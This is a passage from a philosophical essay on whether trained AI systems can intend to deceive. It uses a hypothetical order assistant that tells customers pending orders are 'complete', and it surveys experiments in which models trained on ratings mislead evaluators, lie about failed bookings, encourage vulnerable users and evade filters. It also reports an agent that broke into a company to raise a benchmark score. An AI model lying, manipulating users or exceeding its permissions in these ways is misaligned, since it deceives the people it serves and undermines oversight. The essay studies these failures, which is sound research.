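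Few people object to saying this about a vending machine, but Dennett controversially says it about human minds too. He imagines a person who wants to live until 2401 and builds a robot to protect her while she hibernates. The robot has to find energy, anticipate dangers and make its own plans. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are merely borrowed from its designer, ours are borrowed from natural selection, because our genes built us as survival machines. John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske disagree. They all hold that human thoughts have a meaning of their own, which a vending machine's states lack.

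If Dennett is right, a trained model's purposes can be real even though they come from elsewhere. But he also thinks that when a history of selection supports two descriptions of a function equally well, there is no further fact about which one is correct. Suppose that the replies that made customers believe "complete" in training were exactly the ones that made them feel valued. The developer could still retrain the assistant with the two effects separated, but on Dennett's view there need not be a fact about which of them the original training selected for.

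Dennett also describes an animal that probably doesn't understand the purpose of what it does. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its competitors for food. This is a real reason for the behaviour, and it explains why cuckoos do it. Dennett asks how far the reason is the cuckoo's own and how far it is "free-floating", meaning that selection responded to it but no animal ever had it in mind. He treats this as a matter of degree, with the cuckoo at one end and a cool-headed murderer at the other.

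### Functional and intentional deception

Biologists make a similar distinction about deceptive signals. Female *Photuris* fireflies answer the flashes of males from other species by imitating those males' own females, and they eat the males that approach. This is deception as William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki define it, because the receiver responds to a signal in a way that would suit a different situation, and the signaller benefits. Biologists call this functional deception, since the definition doesn't require the signaller to think about anyone's beliefs. Intentional deception requires the signaller to be trying to make another animal believe something false.

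The order assistant fits the functional definition if its score counts as a benefit. It tells customers that their pending orders are "complete", they respond as they would if that were true, and their response raises the score. Selection also lets us explain the reply by its effects, which is a large part of what we want when we ask why a person lied.

Other parts of intent are missing. Selection can favour a false reply even if nothing in the system represents it as false. A fixed rule also includes no understanding of the hearer. A firefly can flash at a male without representing what the male expects, and an assistant can repeat one word without representing what a customer will conclude from it.

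Animals that adjust their signals to the receiver fall between these extremes. When a predator comes near its nest, a plover may drag a wing as if it were broken and lead the predator away. Carolyn Ristau found that piping plovers watch the intruder and often change their display if it doesn't follow. This is some evidence of an aim, because the bird responds to whether the display is working. But selection could also have produced this response, as another fixed rule for intruders that don't follow. Further tests in situations that no plover has met would help distinguish these explanations, just as unfamiliar situations would help show whether a model has memorised an exception.

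### Selected functions in machine learning

Several philosophers have extended the idea of selected functions from evolution to training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that functions can arise through learning and design as well as evolution, provided that internal states reliably guide successful behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also argues that training gives functions to features of a network, since it preserves combinations of weights because of their effects. He asks when a whole system has a goal, which he considers necessary for being an agent.

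Butlin compares AlexNet, which labels images, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games. During training, AlexNet receives an image, assigns probabilities to the possible labels and then gets the correct label. Its answer has no effect on which image comes next. DQN's moves change the game and therefore what it sees next, and it may have to make a move that earns nothing in order to reach a position where it can score. It learns to do this by adjusting its estimate of a move's value in the direction of an error:

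R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward for the move, Q(s, a) is the current estimate of its value, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best next move. The factor γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a chatbot trained this way opens with a friendly question that earns no reward, and its estimates are 0.2 for the question and 0.9 for its best next reply. With no discounting (γ = 1), the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the estimated value of the question rises, and the chatbot comes to ask it because of the higher-valued reply it makes possible.

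Butlin holds that an output is an action if a system produces it because of learning that was sensitive to the effects of such outputs. A frozen system can therefore still act, because its outputs result from that learning. Kenton and colleagues disagree, holding that a frozen policy is in general not an agent. Butlin's view comes close to the claim that acts inherit their purpose from training.

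On Butlin's account, whether the order assistant has a goal seems to depend on whether we count each reply or each word as an action, and it should not depend on that. Suppose the assistant sends one reply, receives one rating and moves on to an unrelated customer. If the whole reply is the action, the assistant's actions never affect its later inputs. Butlin says that systems for problems of this kind are not generally agents, so the reply would have a function but no goal behind it. If each word is an action, every word becomes part of the input for the next and the rating evaluates the whole sequence, so the same training seems to produce an agent.

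Copying is another difficulty for inheritance. Suppose a second developer uses supervised learning to train a new model to reproduce the reassuring assistant's replies. Butlin argues that such a mimic is not an agent, because customers' responses affected only the training data and its learning process was not sensitive to them. Training selected the copy for matching transcripts, so it does not inherit the original purpose, although its replies would mislead customers in the same way.

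*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects appeals to training history. It proposes that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is its contribution to this, even if those people don't understand the component. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates, and forming those plates is the minerals' function even though no Roman knew about them. The paper argues that this account suits researchers who study the inside of networks, since they usually want to know how a model performs the tasks we use it for now.

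The two accounts imply opposite conclusions about the order assistant. A false "complete" is a malfunction if the assistant's purpose is what the shop deploys it to do, which is to tell customers the status of their orders. Judged by the assistant's training history, the same reply serves its purpose exactly. The proposal is about what a network's internal states represent and isn't meant to settle the intent behind a reply. Still, it shows that "the purpose of the reply" is ambiguous even before intention is considered.

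### When the selector and the actor are different things

The most serious weakness in the comparison between habits and trained policies is that an instance of the order assistant did not adopt the policy it follows. The clerk who speaks in June is the same person who adopted her policy in January, and she can remember that decision, reconsider it and be ashamed of it. The instance came into existence when the customer opened the chat and has no memory of the ratings.

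The separation between selecting a policy and acting on it does not by itself prevent an act from inheriting the policy's purpose. A judge can share a legislator's aim even though they are different people. Training and the instance are also connected, because the instance runs on the weights that training shaped. Dretske suggested that an internal state acquires its function while an individual learns, and Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. This is less of a problem for a network with fixed weights than for an animal, because the network's learning period ends when the developer stops updating the weights.

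But continuity of mechanism is not enough for an act to inherit the purpose. People like sweet food because ancestors who liked it stored more energy. A man who eats a slice of cake does not thereby intend to store energy, and he may be trying to lose weight. He is acting on the taste for sweetness that selection gave him. Dennett also allows that our interests can diverge from those of our genes, and that his robot might act against the person it was built to protect.

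Training could leave a similar gap if it gave the network only a tendency to use reassuring words. The reply would then have the function of producing a false belief, but the instance would not be aiming to produce one. For the instance to inherit the purpose, training would have to leave something in the network that represents the customer's belief and influences the reply because of how the reply would affect that belief.

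A system of this kind would satisfy a stricter standard than Butlin's. He says that his account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. According to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, only systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. Butlin's earlier paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that could do this by predicting how a user would respond, evaluating the resulting state of the conversation and choosing its words accordingly.

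Even then, one calculated reply might not be enough. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents need mechanisms to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, which he thinks most accounts of AI agency have overlooked. An assistant that misled customers about pending orders but volunteered the truth whenever they asked about delivery dates would be working against itself, and might have several selected habits but no aim that they all serve.

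If an instance looks ahead and chooses "complete" for its effect on the customer, its intention does not depend on inheritance, regardless of where the aim came from. The fixed-rule assistant has no such aim, and its reply inherits a function from training rather than an intention.

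## What do experiments on trained systems show about each level?

Experiments can partly answer whether training leaves a model with an aim or only a habit. To study the policy level, researchers have trained models on people's ratings and checked whether the ratings favoured misleading replies. To study the action level, they have changed one fact in a trained model's context and checked whether the model still misled people. They have also searched models' written reasoning and internal activity for signs of an aim.

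### Training on human judgments

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes an early test with human subjects. The test used two small models that are now old. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average). Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

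For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had tried about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

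| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

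People approved of the outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become lazier. The question-answering model had learned to fabricate more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programs had become harder to read but usually passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

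As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. The flawed rewards therefore explain the effect, and this is good evidence that training selected outputs that mislead people.

It is less clear that training selected them because they mislead people. In the programming task, two automatic tests determined the reward, so evaluators' beliefs did not affect it. Ward and colleagues' definition requires a causal path from the decision, through the intended outcome, to the utility. By that definition, the evaluators' false beliefs were a by-product of passing simple tests. In the question-answering task, people's judgments did affect the reward, but only through a reward model that was no longer being trained. Changing evaluators' beliefs would not have changed the reward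 unless the researchers had collected new judgments.

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where U stands for "unintended", because they used ordinary rewards, data and prompts and did not try to produce misleading outputs. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers induce such behaviour deliberately, for example by fine-tuning a model to write flawed code whenever it sees a trigger. "Unintended" describes the developers' aims and leaves open what the training process or the model intended, and who is responsible for the effect.

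They also tested a probe, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity. A similar probe had detected the deliberately flawed code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. On the model trained with flawed rewards, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have represented its errors as errors, since a small model that argues for a wrong answer may have misunderstood the passage. Or the probe may have measured the wrong thing. The experiment shows selection, but not that the model represented the falsehood.

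### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a setup much closer to the order assistant. A user asks an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users who hear about the error tend to give a thumbs down. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which safety training had left almost entirely well behaved, and repeatedly retrained it on the latest ratings. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

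Another model then removed harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was worse at recognising. When the filter blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating, training produced another, as an agent pursuing good ratings would. This supports the view that training selected the lie as a means to good ratings. A direct test of policy-level intention would show every user a convincing confirmation, whatever the assistant replied, and retrain on the new ratings.

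The assistant had the error message in its context, so it had enough information to know that its claim was false. But Williams and colleagues did not separately measure whether the trained model still represented the error when it lied. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence of selection and weaker evidence that the model represented its claim as false.

In another of their settings, users ask a chatbot for support with a harmful desire, such as a temptation to use drugs. Only 2% of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The trained model learned to encourage that 2% and to give the rest appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained model was indistinguishable from the original.

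This targeting is in-context adaptation, but it doesn't establish that an instance has an aim. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. A fixed rule of encouraging anyone who seems gullible would produce the same pattern. To find out whether an instance was pursuing approval, a researcher would need to test the model with a gullible user who made clear that she would give the same rating whatever it told her.

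Language models played the users in these experiments, and real people may rate replies differently. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, and their results are some evidence that the general problem does not depend on simulated users, although their tasks were less personal.

### Does the model still represent the truth?

A model might make a false claim because training has confused it about the facts. To check this, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's beliefs separately from its claims. The study used assistants in a simulated shop, where a customer wants a product with a particular feature. In some cases the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it didn't, and in the rest it wasn't told either way.

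After Llama-3-8B was trained on user satisfaction, it claimed more often that a product had a feature. The rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the model had information that the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to each answer. The training appeared to leave these estimates largely intact but weaken their connection to the model's claims.

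They summarise this connection in a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that disregards the truth:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it claims that the statement is true. An honest assistant has an r near 1, and one that always claims the opposite of what it believes has an r near −1. Both score close to 0 on the index, because their claims depend on their beliefs. An assistant whose claims don't depend on its beliefs scores close to 1. Training raised the index by about 0.29.

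Of the early training experiments, this one comes closest to showing both that training selected misleading claims and that the model represented the truth. However, it suggests that the model had become indifferent to the truth, not that it had learned to state the opposite. The always-reassuring order assistant is an extreme case of this indifference, since it could represent the order's status accurately without that representation affecting its replies.

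Shkolnikov gives a reason for caution about asking a model what it believed earlier. Suppose a user tells several copies of a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the copies have run without randomness so far, they are all in exactly the same state. If the user then asks for the number and the copies sample their answers at random, one may answer 7 and another 3, so they cannot have made those different choices before the question. He calls the mistake of treating a later answer as evidence of an earlier choice "deferred commitment". A multiple-choice question also puts a model into a new state, so its answer is indirect evidence of what the model represented while it was talking to the customer.

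Probes can avoid this problem because they read the network while it produces the false answer. But if researchers fit a truth probe only on conversations in which the model is honest, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give, and the probe may learn to detect the model's upcoming answer instead of the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes fitted this way scored near zero on deceptive answers, while probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive conversations scored a perfect 1.000 at the network's final layer. The second kind scored 1.000 even on a policy that had learned from rewards to answer falsely and that answered falsely in every trial evaluated with a rival. The near-zero scores therefore don't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

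This shows both selection and a surviving representation of the truth, at least for that policy, so Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful probe is only weak evidence that their model lacked such a representation. But a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the policy answered falsely because it represented the truth.

Rewarding deception does not always produce more of it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested this with customer-service agents. Training for honesty reduced their lying, but none of the rewards that favoured the company increased it beyond noise. Fine-tuning the agents on how well they deceived customers made their lies in ordinary conversations more successful, but did not make them lie more often when they had an incentive to. This may be because training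 can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already. An investigator cannot infer that training selected for deception just because the reward favoured it.

### Changing one fact for a trained model

Ward and colleagues' test of behavioural intention checks whether a system changes its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed. It gives its clearest results in CoinRun, a simple game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin, normally at the far right. The agent that ignored a coin placed in front of it had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. Other researchers trained an agent on levels with the coin in many different places, and it went to the coin wherever it was. When the coin was right in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end of the level. By the test, it had intended to get the coin.

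Both agents had earned their rewards by collecting coins. At the policy level, the coin helps explain why training selected either policy, but at the action level only the second agent was pursuing it. Training on the same reward can therefore produce either an agent that aims for the coin or one with a habit that happens to collect it. However, Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes, so for the first agent they showed only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for what it did.

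They applied the same test to GPT-4. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, it tells him to chew a regular aspirin unless he is allergic. They treat the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention, because it recommended the aspirin once that was guaranteed.

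This interpretation is plausible, but the added sentence both guarantees an outcome and describes a different medical situation, for which GPT-4 may have learned different advice. A better comparison would include a third conversation that mentioned an ambulance but left it uncertain whether he would get help. In the banana game, the user's suggestion of an apple served as a control of this kind, and GPT-4 kept hinting at a banana. The translation of the C-4 instructions had no such control, so we cannot tell from it whether GPT-4 had failed to recognise them at first or had changed its priorities.

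Newer studies make more systematic comparisons. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases on matters such as refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In 64 of them, a written rule entitles the customer to what she asks for. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and its later conversation counts towards the deception score only if it answers correctly. It then talks to the customer under one of three prompts. One contains no conflicting incentive, another gives it a private business objective that favours refusing her, and a third explicitly tells it to deny the entitlement and invent a reason.

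The study covered eighteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When given only the business objective, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several domains. An explicit instruction to deceive substantially increased deception in most models. The first question makes ignorance a much less likely explanation for the lies. However, because the model answers it in a separate conversation, the answer shows only that the policy can work out what the customer is owed, not that the instance talking to her has done so.

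Adding a business objective makes the customer's false belief more valuable, so an agent that aims to deceive should lie more. But a model could also lie more because it has a habit of denying refunds whenever its prompt mentions costs. To separate these explanations, researchers could instead guarantee the outcome by adding a customer who already believes, wrongly, that she is owed nothing and will not ask again. A model that intended to produce this belief would have no further reason to lie about what she is owed.

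Shkolnikov's experiments come closer to this. They build on a test by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied both the role and the pressure to perform, and that the researchers recorded sampled replies, which can differ from what the model scores most highly. He proposes comparing a false denial by a model that traded on the tip, which can protect its gains, with a false confession by a model that did not trade, which gains it nothing. A merely unreliable model might produce either falsehood, so a preference for only the profitable one suggests that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to the choice.

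His experiments that varied what the recipient knew match the action-level test most directly, because nobody can be misled about something she already knows. He found some cases where varying the recipient's knowledge changed the model's preference, and others where the model's behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that would make it deceptive.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* measures intent less directly, using puzzles about whether one person can contact another through a chain of links. In some puzzles, a link is missing. The score for "deceptive intention" is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a correct "yes" to the probability of a correct "no" on an equally difficult puzzle. A model that gets 90% of the "yes" puzzles and 60% of the "no" puzzles right scores log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A score far from zero is meant to indicate a hidden goal, but a model that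 tends to fill in missing links would also get a high score, even if it had no aim of affecting what anyone believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* accepts that the score is not enough to confirm deception.

### What a model's reasoning shows

The reasoning a model writes before it replies may not reliably show its intentions. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a private scratchpad, which it had not used during training. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. It was often willing to manipulate or deceive people for their own supposed benefit, and it sometimes misread the conversation to justify the reply that training had rewarded. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do.

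If this reasoning reflects how the model chose its reply, the model intended to mislead users in order to help them. But training had selected the replies for their ratings, and the model rarely gave ratings as a reason in its reasoning. The reply would then be intended at both levels, but for a different purpose at each. Williams and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They cite studies by Miles Turpin, Tamera Lanham and others, which found that written reasoning can misrepresent the process that produced an answer.

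If a model explains a choice only after making it, the explanation may be what Shkolnikov calls a confabulation, a rationale generated from the choice itself. But reasoning written before a reply can influence the reply, because the model generates the reply from text that includes the reasoning.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) tries to measure this influence. It places models in five situations where deception would be useful but no prompt asks for it, such as selling a car with defects that the buyer can't see. It then looks for the sentence in the model's reasoning at which deception becomes much more likely. If there is such a sentence, the reasoning affects whether the model deceives. This doesn't establish that the reasoning is faithful, because a sentence can make a lie more likely without stating the reason for it. For example, a seller's decision to "emphasise the positives" might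 lead to a false claim even though it doesn't mention the buyer's beliefs.

### Looking for an intention inside the network

Another approach is to disable parts of a network and see which ones a lie depends on. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) did this with models that had been told to lie. The important activity occurred at "dummy tokens", which the network used as a kind of scratchpad. Around the tenth layer, these tokens took in information about the subject of the question. In the next layer or two, they took in the words expressing the intent, such as "lie" or "deceive". Blocking either connection disrupted the lying.

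This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide. But a word in the prompt specifies the intent, so the experiment shows how the network carries out an instruction to lie. A lie that training has selected, or that an instance produces for its own ends, may work differently. *The Truth Was Never Gone* at first seemed to find a difference between instructed and reward-trained deception, but it did not reappear in matched comparisons with other model families.

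KnownLieBench includes a small pilot study of whether models still represent what a customer is owed just before replying to her. In one of the two models, the internal signal still depended on her entitlement at that point. In both, the signal was weaker when the prompt explicitly called for deception. These results bear on whether a model represents its claim as false. But an intention to deceive also involves the listener's beliefs, and a signal about the customer's entitlement doesn't show whether the model represents what she will believe.

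An intention to deceive may not have a single location in a network. In some models, researchers have found one direction in the network's activity that reliably controls whether the model refuses a request. A deception detector would be simple to build if an intention to deceive worked the same way. But the intention could consist of several simpler states, such as a representation of the facts, a prediction of what the listener will conclude, and a goal that the listener's mistake would serve. The network might also store the same information in several forms and use different ones for differently worded questions.

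The network may also contain nothing that corresponds to the intention. A chess program that searches through possible moves will choose the move it evaluates as better, but the information that this move is better may not be stored anywhere, because it comes from the search as a whole. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. His mistake is to expect one more building, when the university is the way everything he has seen is organised. An investigator who expects to find an intention alongside a network's other features could be making the same mistake.

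If so, even a perfect map of a network's features might not include one labelled "intends to deceive". Behavioural tests would be unaffected because they depend on how the whole system responds when an outcome is guaranteed. Researchers could still study the parts separately, for example by testing whether a model that lies can predict what its listener will believe.

### The case for scepticism

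Some researchers think that claims about AI intentions go beyond the evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the earlier researchers relied too heavily on striking anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. A single transcript in which a model seems to plot against its user could easily lead researchers to make the same mistakes.

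Shkolnikov makes a similar point with a program that flips two coins. One determines whether it prints that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it prints that it will tell the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and not tell the user. Someone who saw only those outputs might call the program deceitful, but nothing in it selected that combination for its effect on anyone. Weighting the coins toward this combination would make it more common without making it intentional.

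These objections do most to weaken claims based on a few conversations. They are weaker against controlled comparisons, because a program that flips coins would not respond to a change in what its listener knows. The remaining dispute is about what to call a system that does respond. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu hold that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and explain a language model's bullshit by its designers' intent. Liang and colleagues instead use the terms "effective belief", meaning how a model represents the world, and "effective intent", meaning which outcomes it prioritises.

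A third option is to define deception by its effects, without requiring intention, as Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) do in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field. On their definition, a system deceives when its signal gives someone a belief that differs from the system's own, that person acts reasonably on the belief, and the action benefits the system or could do so. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant would therefore deceive its users if it registered that the booking had failed, even if it told them otherwise only out of habit. Because the definition compares the user's belief with the system's, an investigator could ignore the assistant's aims but would still need evidence of what it represented when it told the user that her ticket was booked.

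## Is it the model, the training process or the developer that deceives?

An investigator can show that an assistant's replies leave users with false beliefs and still not know who, if anyone, deceived them. In the order example, a developer chose customer ratings as the target, a training process selected the reassuring rule, and an instance of the model sent the reply. The traditional definition requires one deceiver who believes a claim is false and intends someone else to believe it. But the developer may never have heard of this customer, the training process has no beliefs about her, and the instance may only be following a rule.

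### The developer

Of these candidates, only the developer uncontroversially has intentions. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that people supply all the intention behind an AI system's output. Machine learning cannot begin until someone has specified an objective, and he traces each output to human choices in five layers. In the order example, they would be:

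- **Layer 0, the objective.** Someone decided to maximise customers' ratings.
- **Layer 1, training and alignment.** The developer chose the data and the methods that shaped the model's behaviour.
- **Layer 2, deployment.** The shop wrote the assistant's prompt, connected it to the database and decided which safeguards to add.
- **Layer 3, use.** The customer asked whether her order was complete.
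- **Layer 4, duty of care.** The people who operate and use the assistant watch for harm and correct it, or fail to.

Hilbert distinguishes a goal, which the objective function encodes, from an intention, which is a person's act of choosing and endorsing that goal. He argues that an output expresses a "realized intention" that combines the human intentions from the layers and was not formed by the machine. The chain from people to output would break only if a system replaced its objective with goals that did not derive from any human input. He believes no existing system can do this. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, is concerned with liability for harm in general rather than with deception.

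An objection is that a developer can choose an objective without intending every result of pursuing it. One of Hilbert's own examples is a healthcare algorithm whose designers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The algorithm gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients, but Hilbert accepts that the designers meant no harm. He also compares machine learning to giving a machine a destination and telling it to find the best route. The order assistant's developer likewise chose high ratings as the goal, without choosing false beliefs as the way to reach them.

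The test for intention also applies to the developer, who chooses the objective. Suppose she chose ratings over paying auditors to compare replies with the database because auditors cost more, and she gains nothing from customers' mistakes. If customers were certain to hold the false belief anyway, ratings would still be cheaper, so she did not intend the belief. Now suppose another developer would have paid for auditors, but switched to ratings because a trial showed that false reassurance reduced cancellations. If customers were certain to hold the belief anyway, the second developer would have no reason to switch, so she did intend it. Both developers could write exactly the same objective function, so we can't tell from the function alone what the person who chose it intended.

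Hilbert cites Anscombe's view that people cannot disown the means they use to reach their ends. This applies to the second developer, who wanted fewer cancellations and used false beliefs to get them. It is less convincing for the first, because training produced those means without her choosing them. Her end did not require them either, since an honest assistant would also have earned good ratings.

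His main answer is that people can be responsible for an output nobody specifically intended if they made deliberate decisions and could foresee that category of output as a risk. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer shaped the probabilities, though she does not choose how the die lands. Her culpability ranges from purpose and knowledge down to recklessness and negligence, depending on what she knew or should have known about those probabilities.

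Hilbert extends this to behaviour that nobody predicted. In July 2026, an AI agent being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark, with its safety classifiers switched off, broke into an unaffiliated company to improve its score. Hilbert holds that when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal, the people who gave it that goal become more responsible for specifying it.

By this standard, the order assistant's developer has little excuse. Her assistant gives every customer with a pending order the same false reply, so a test on a handful of pending orders would have revealed it. Experiments published in 2024, including those by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, had also shown that training on people's approval can produce misleading replies.

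The developer is responsible for the harm because it was foreseeable, but someone can be responsible for a false belief without having deceived anyone. A station manager who should have noticed that a timetable was out of date is negligent towards the passengers who rely on it, but he has not deceived them. If he notices and leaves it up because late passengers buy more coffee, he deceives them. Similarly, the order assistant's developer would become a deceiver if she learned about its false replies and kept it running because she wanted people to believe them. If she kept it running only because retraining was expensive, she would be a deceiver only if oblique intent is enough for deception.

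Hilbert compares the layers to raising a child, with the objective as the parents' choice of language and values, training as discipline, and deployment as school rules. The comparison is a good reason to hold several people responsible for one output. His denial that the machine forms intentions of its own needs a separate argument, because children form their own intentions even when all their values come from parents and teachers. Tracing a model's aim back to people therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

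### Deception by design

A system can deceive by design even when the part that produces its replies has no intention to mislead. Starace and colleagues, who assess intent at the level of design, describe a character that two of them built for a text-based role-playing game. One module infers a profile of what the player wants. The next stage replaces it with a false profile, and a final stage gives advice that would suit the false one. That final stage could be giving the best advice it can for the profile it receives, but the real player is still misled, as the designers intended when they added the swap.

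In tests with language models as players, 95.8% of the character's deception used true statements and selective framing instead of fabrication. The effect on behaviour was modest, averaging 7.3 percentage points across 36 types of player. An investigator who checked the replies for false statements would have missed most of the deception, and one who looked for an aim in the final stage might have found only an aim to help.

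Starace and colleagues add that a developer decides what an algorithm operates on, so building it to promote a claim that it does not encode as true is an explicit design choice. This holds for the game character, whose designers knew what the swap was for. But Starace and colleagues also discuss evaluations in which models from several companies misled people although, by the paper's account, nobody had designed, trained or rewarded the models to do so. If intention could lie only in the design, there would be none in these cases. By the paper's own definition, the models would then not have deceived anyone, although the paper describes their behaviour as strategic deception.

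### The training process

By the retraining test, the process that produced the fixed-rule assistant intended customers' false beliefs, although the assistant itself did not. To be a deceiver in the traditional sense, the process would also have to believe that the replies were false. Training was somewhat sensitive to truth, because each false statement lowered the score by 0.05. But the procedure used scores to adjust weights, and nothing in it needed to represent a customer, what she expected, or what she would conclude from the word "complete".

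Another objection is that training ended months before this customer asked about her order. Delay alone does not rule out deception, since someone who forges a letter and hides it in an archive may deceive a historian who finds it a century later. The forger has a future reader in mind and writes what that reader will believe. Training used only earlier customers' ratings, and the reply misleads today's customer because she happens to respond as they did. The delay matters here because the training process had no beliefs about future customers that could connect it to her.

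If the developer retrains the assistant every week on the latest ratings, the training process keeps responding to the customers whom the assistant is misleading. The process still has no beliefs about them, but it matters because it could restore the false replies after the developer has removed them by hand. Training can thus be the best explanation of why customers hold false beliefs without meeting the other conditions for being their deceiver.

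### The weights, the character or the conversation

"The model" could refer to the weights, a file that a company can copy to thousands of machines. It could also refer to the assistant as a character, with a name and manner that customers recognise across conversations, or to the instance that answered this customer, which had only her conversation as its context.

It is hard to ascribe one set of intentions to the weights, though they are a natural candidate for the deceiver because every false reply depends on them and they store whatever the network has learned about orders and customers. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a language model learns from text by many writers with different beliefs, desires and intentions. It starts with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and its context narrows down the hypothetical author whose text it continues. Two shops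 could run the same weights at the same time, one to hide delays and the other to warn customers about them. If the weights had both aims, they would be working against themselves. It is more accurate to say that they are disposed to produce instances with different aims in different contexts.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has that belief, whether or not it really does. In his view, these quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware. He compares them to the separate work and home selves of employees in the television series *Severance*, which share a body but no memories. Two of the shop's customers likewise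 talk to systems that share weights but not memories.

This suits questions about deception because the conversation contains the information a deceiver would need: the order's status, the customer's question and the reply. The action-level test also takes place in the conversation, since the developer guarantees the customer's belief by changing what the conversation contains. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out phenomenology. This objection matters more to someone who wants to understand what it is like to talk to a chatbot than to a developer who needs to know what to change.

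The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation except the text. He points out that three consecutive messages may go to data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that a second copy of the same model is more like a doctor with all of the first doctor's memories and dispositions than one who merely shares the patient's notes. They accept that this reply does not cover services that send different messages to different models. Chalmers makes a related comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even if several machines around the world maintain it.

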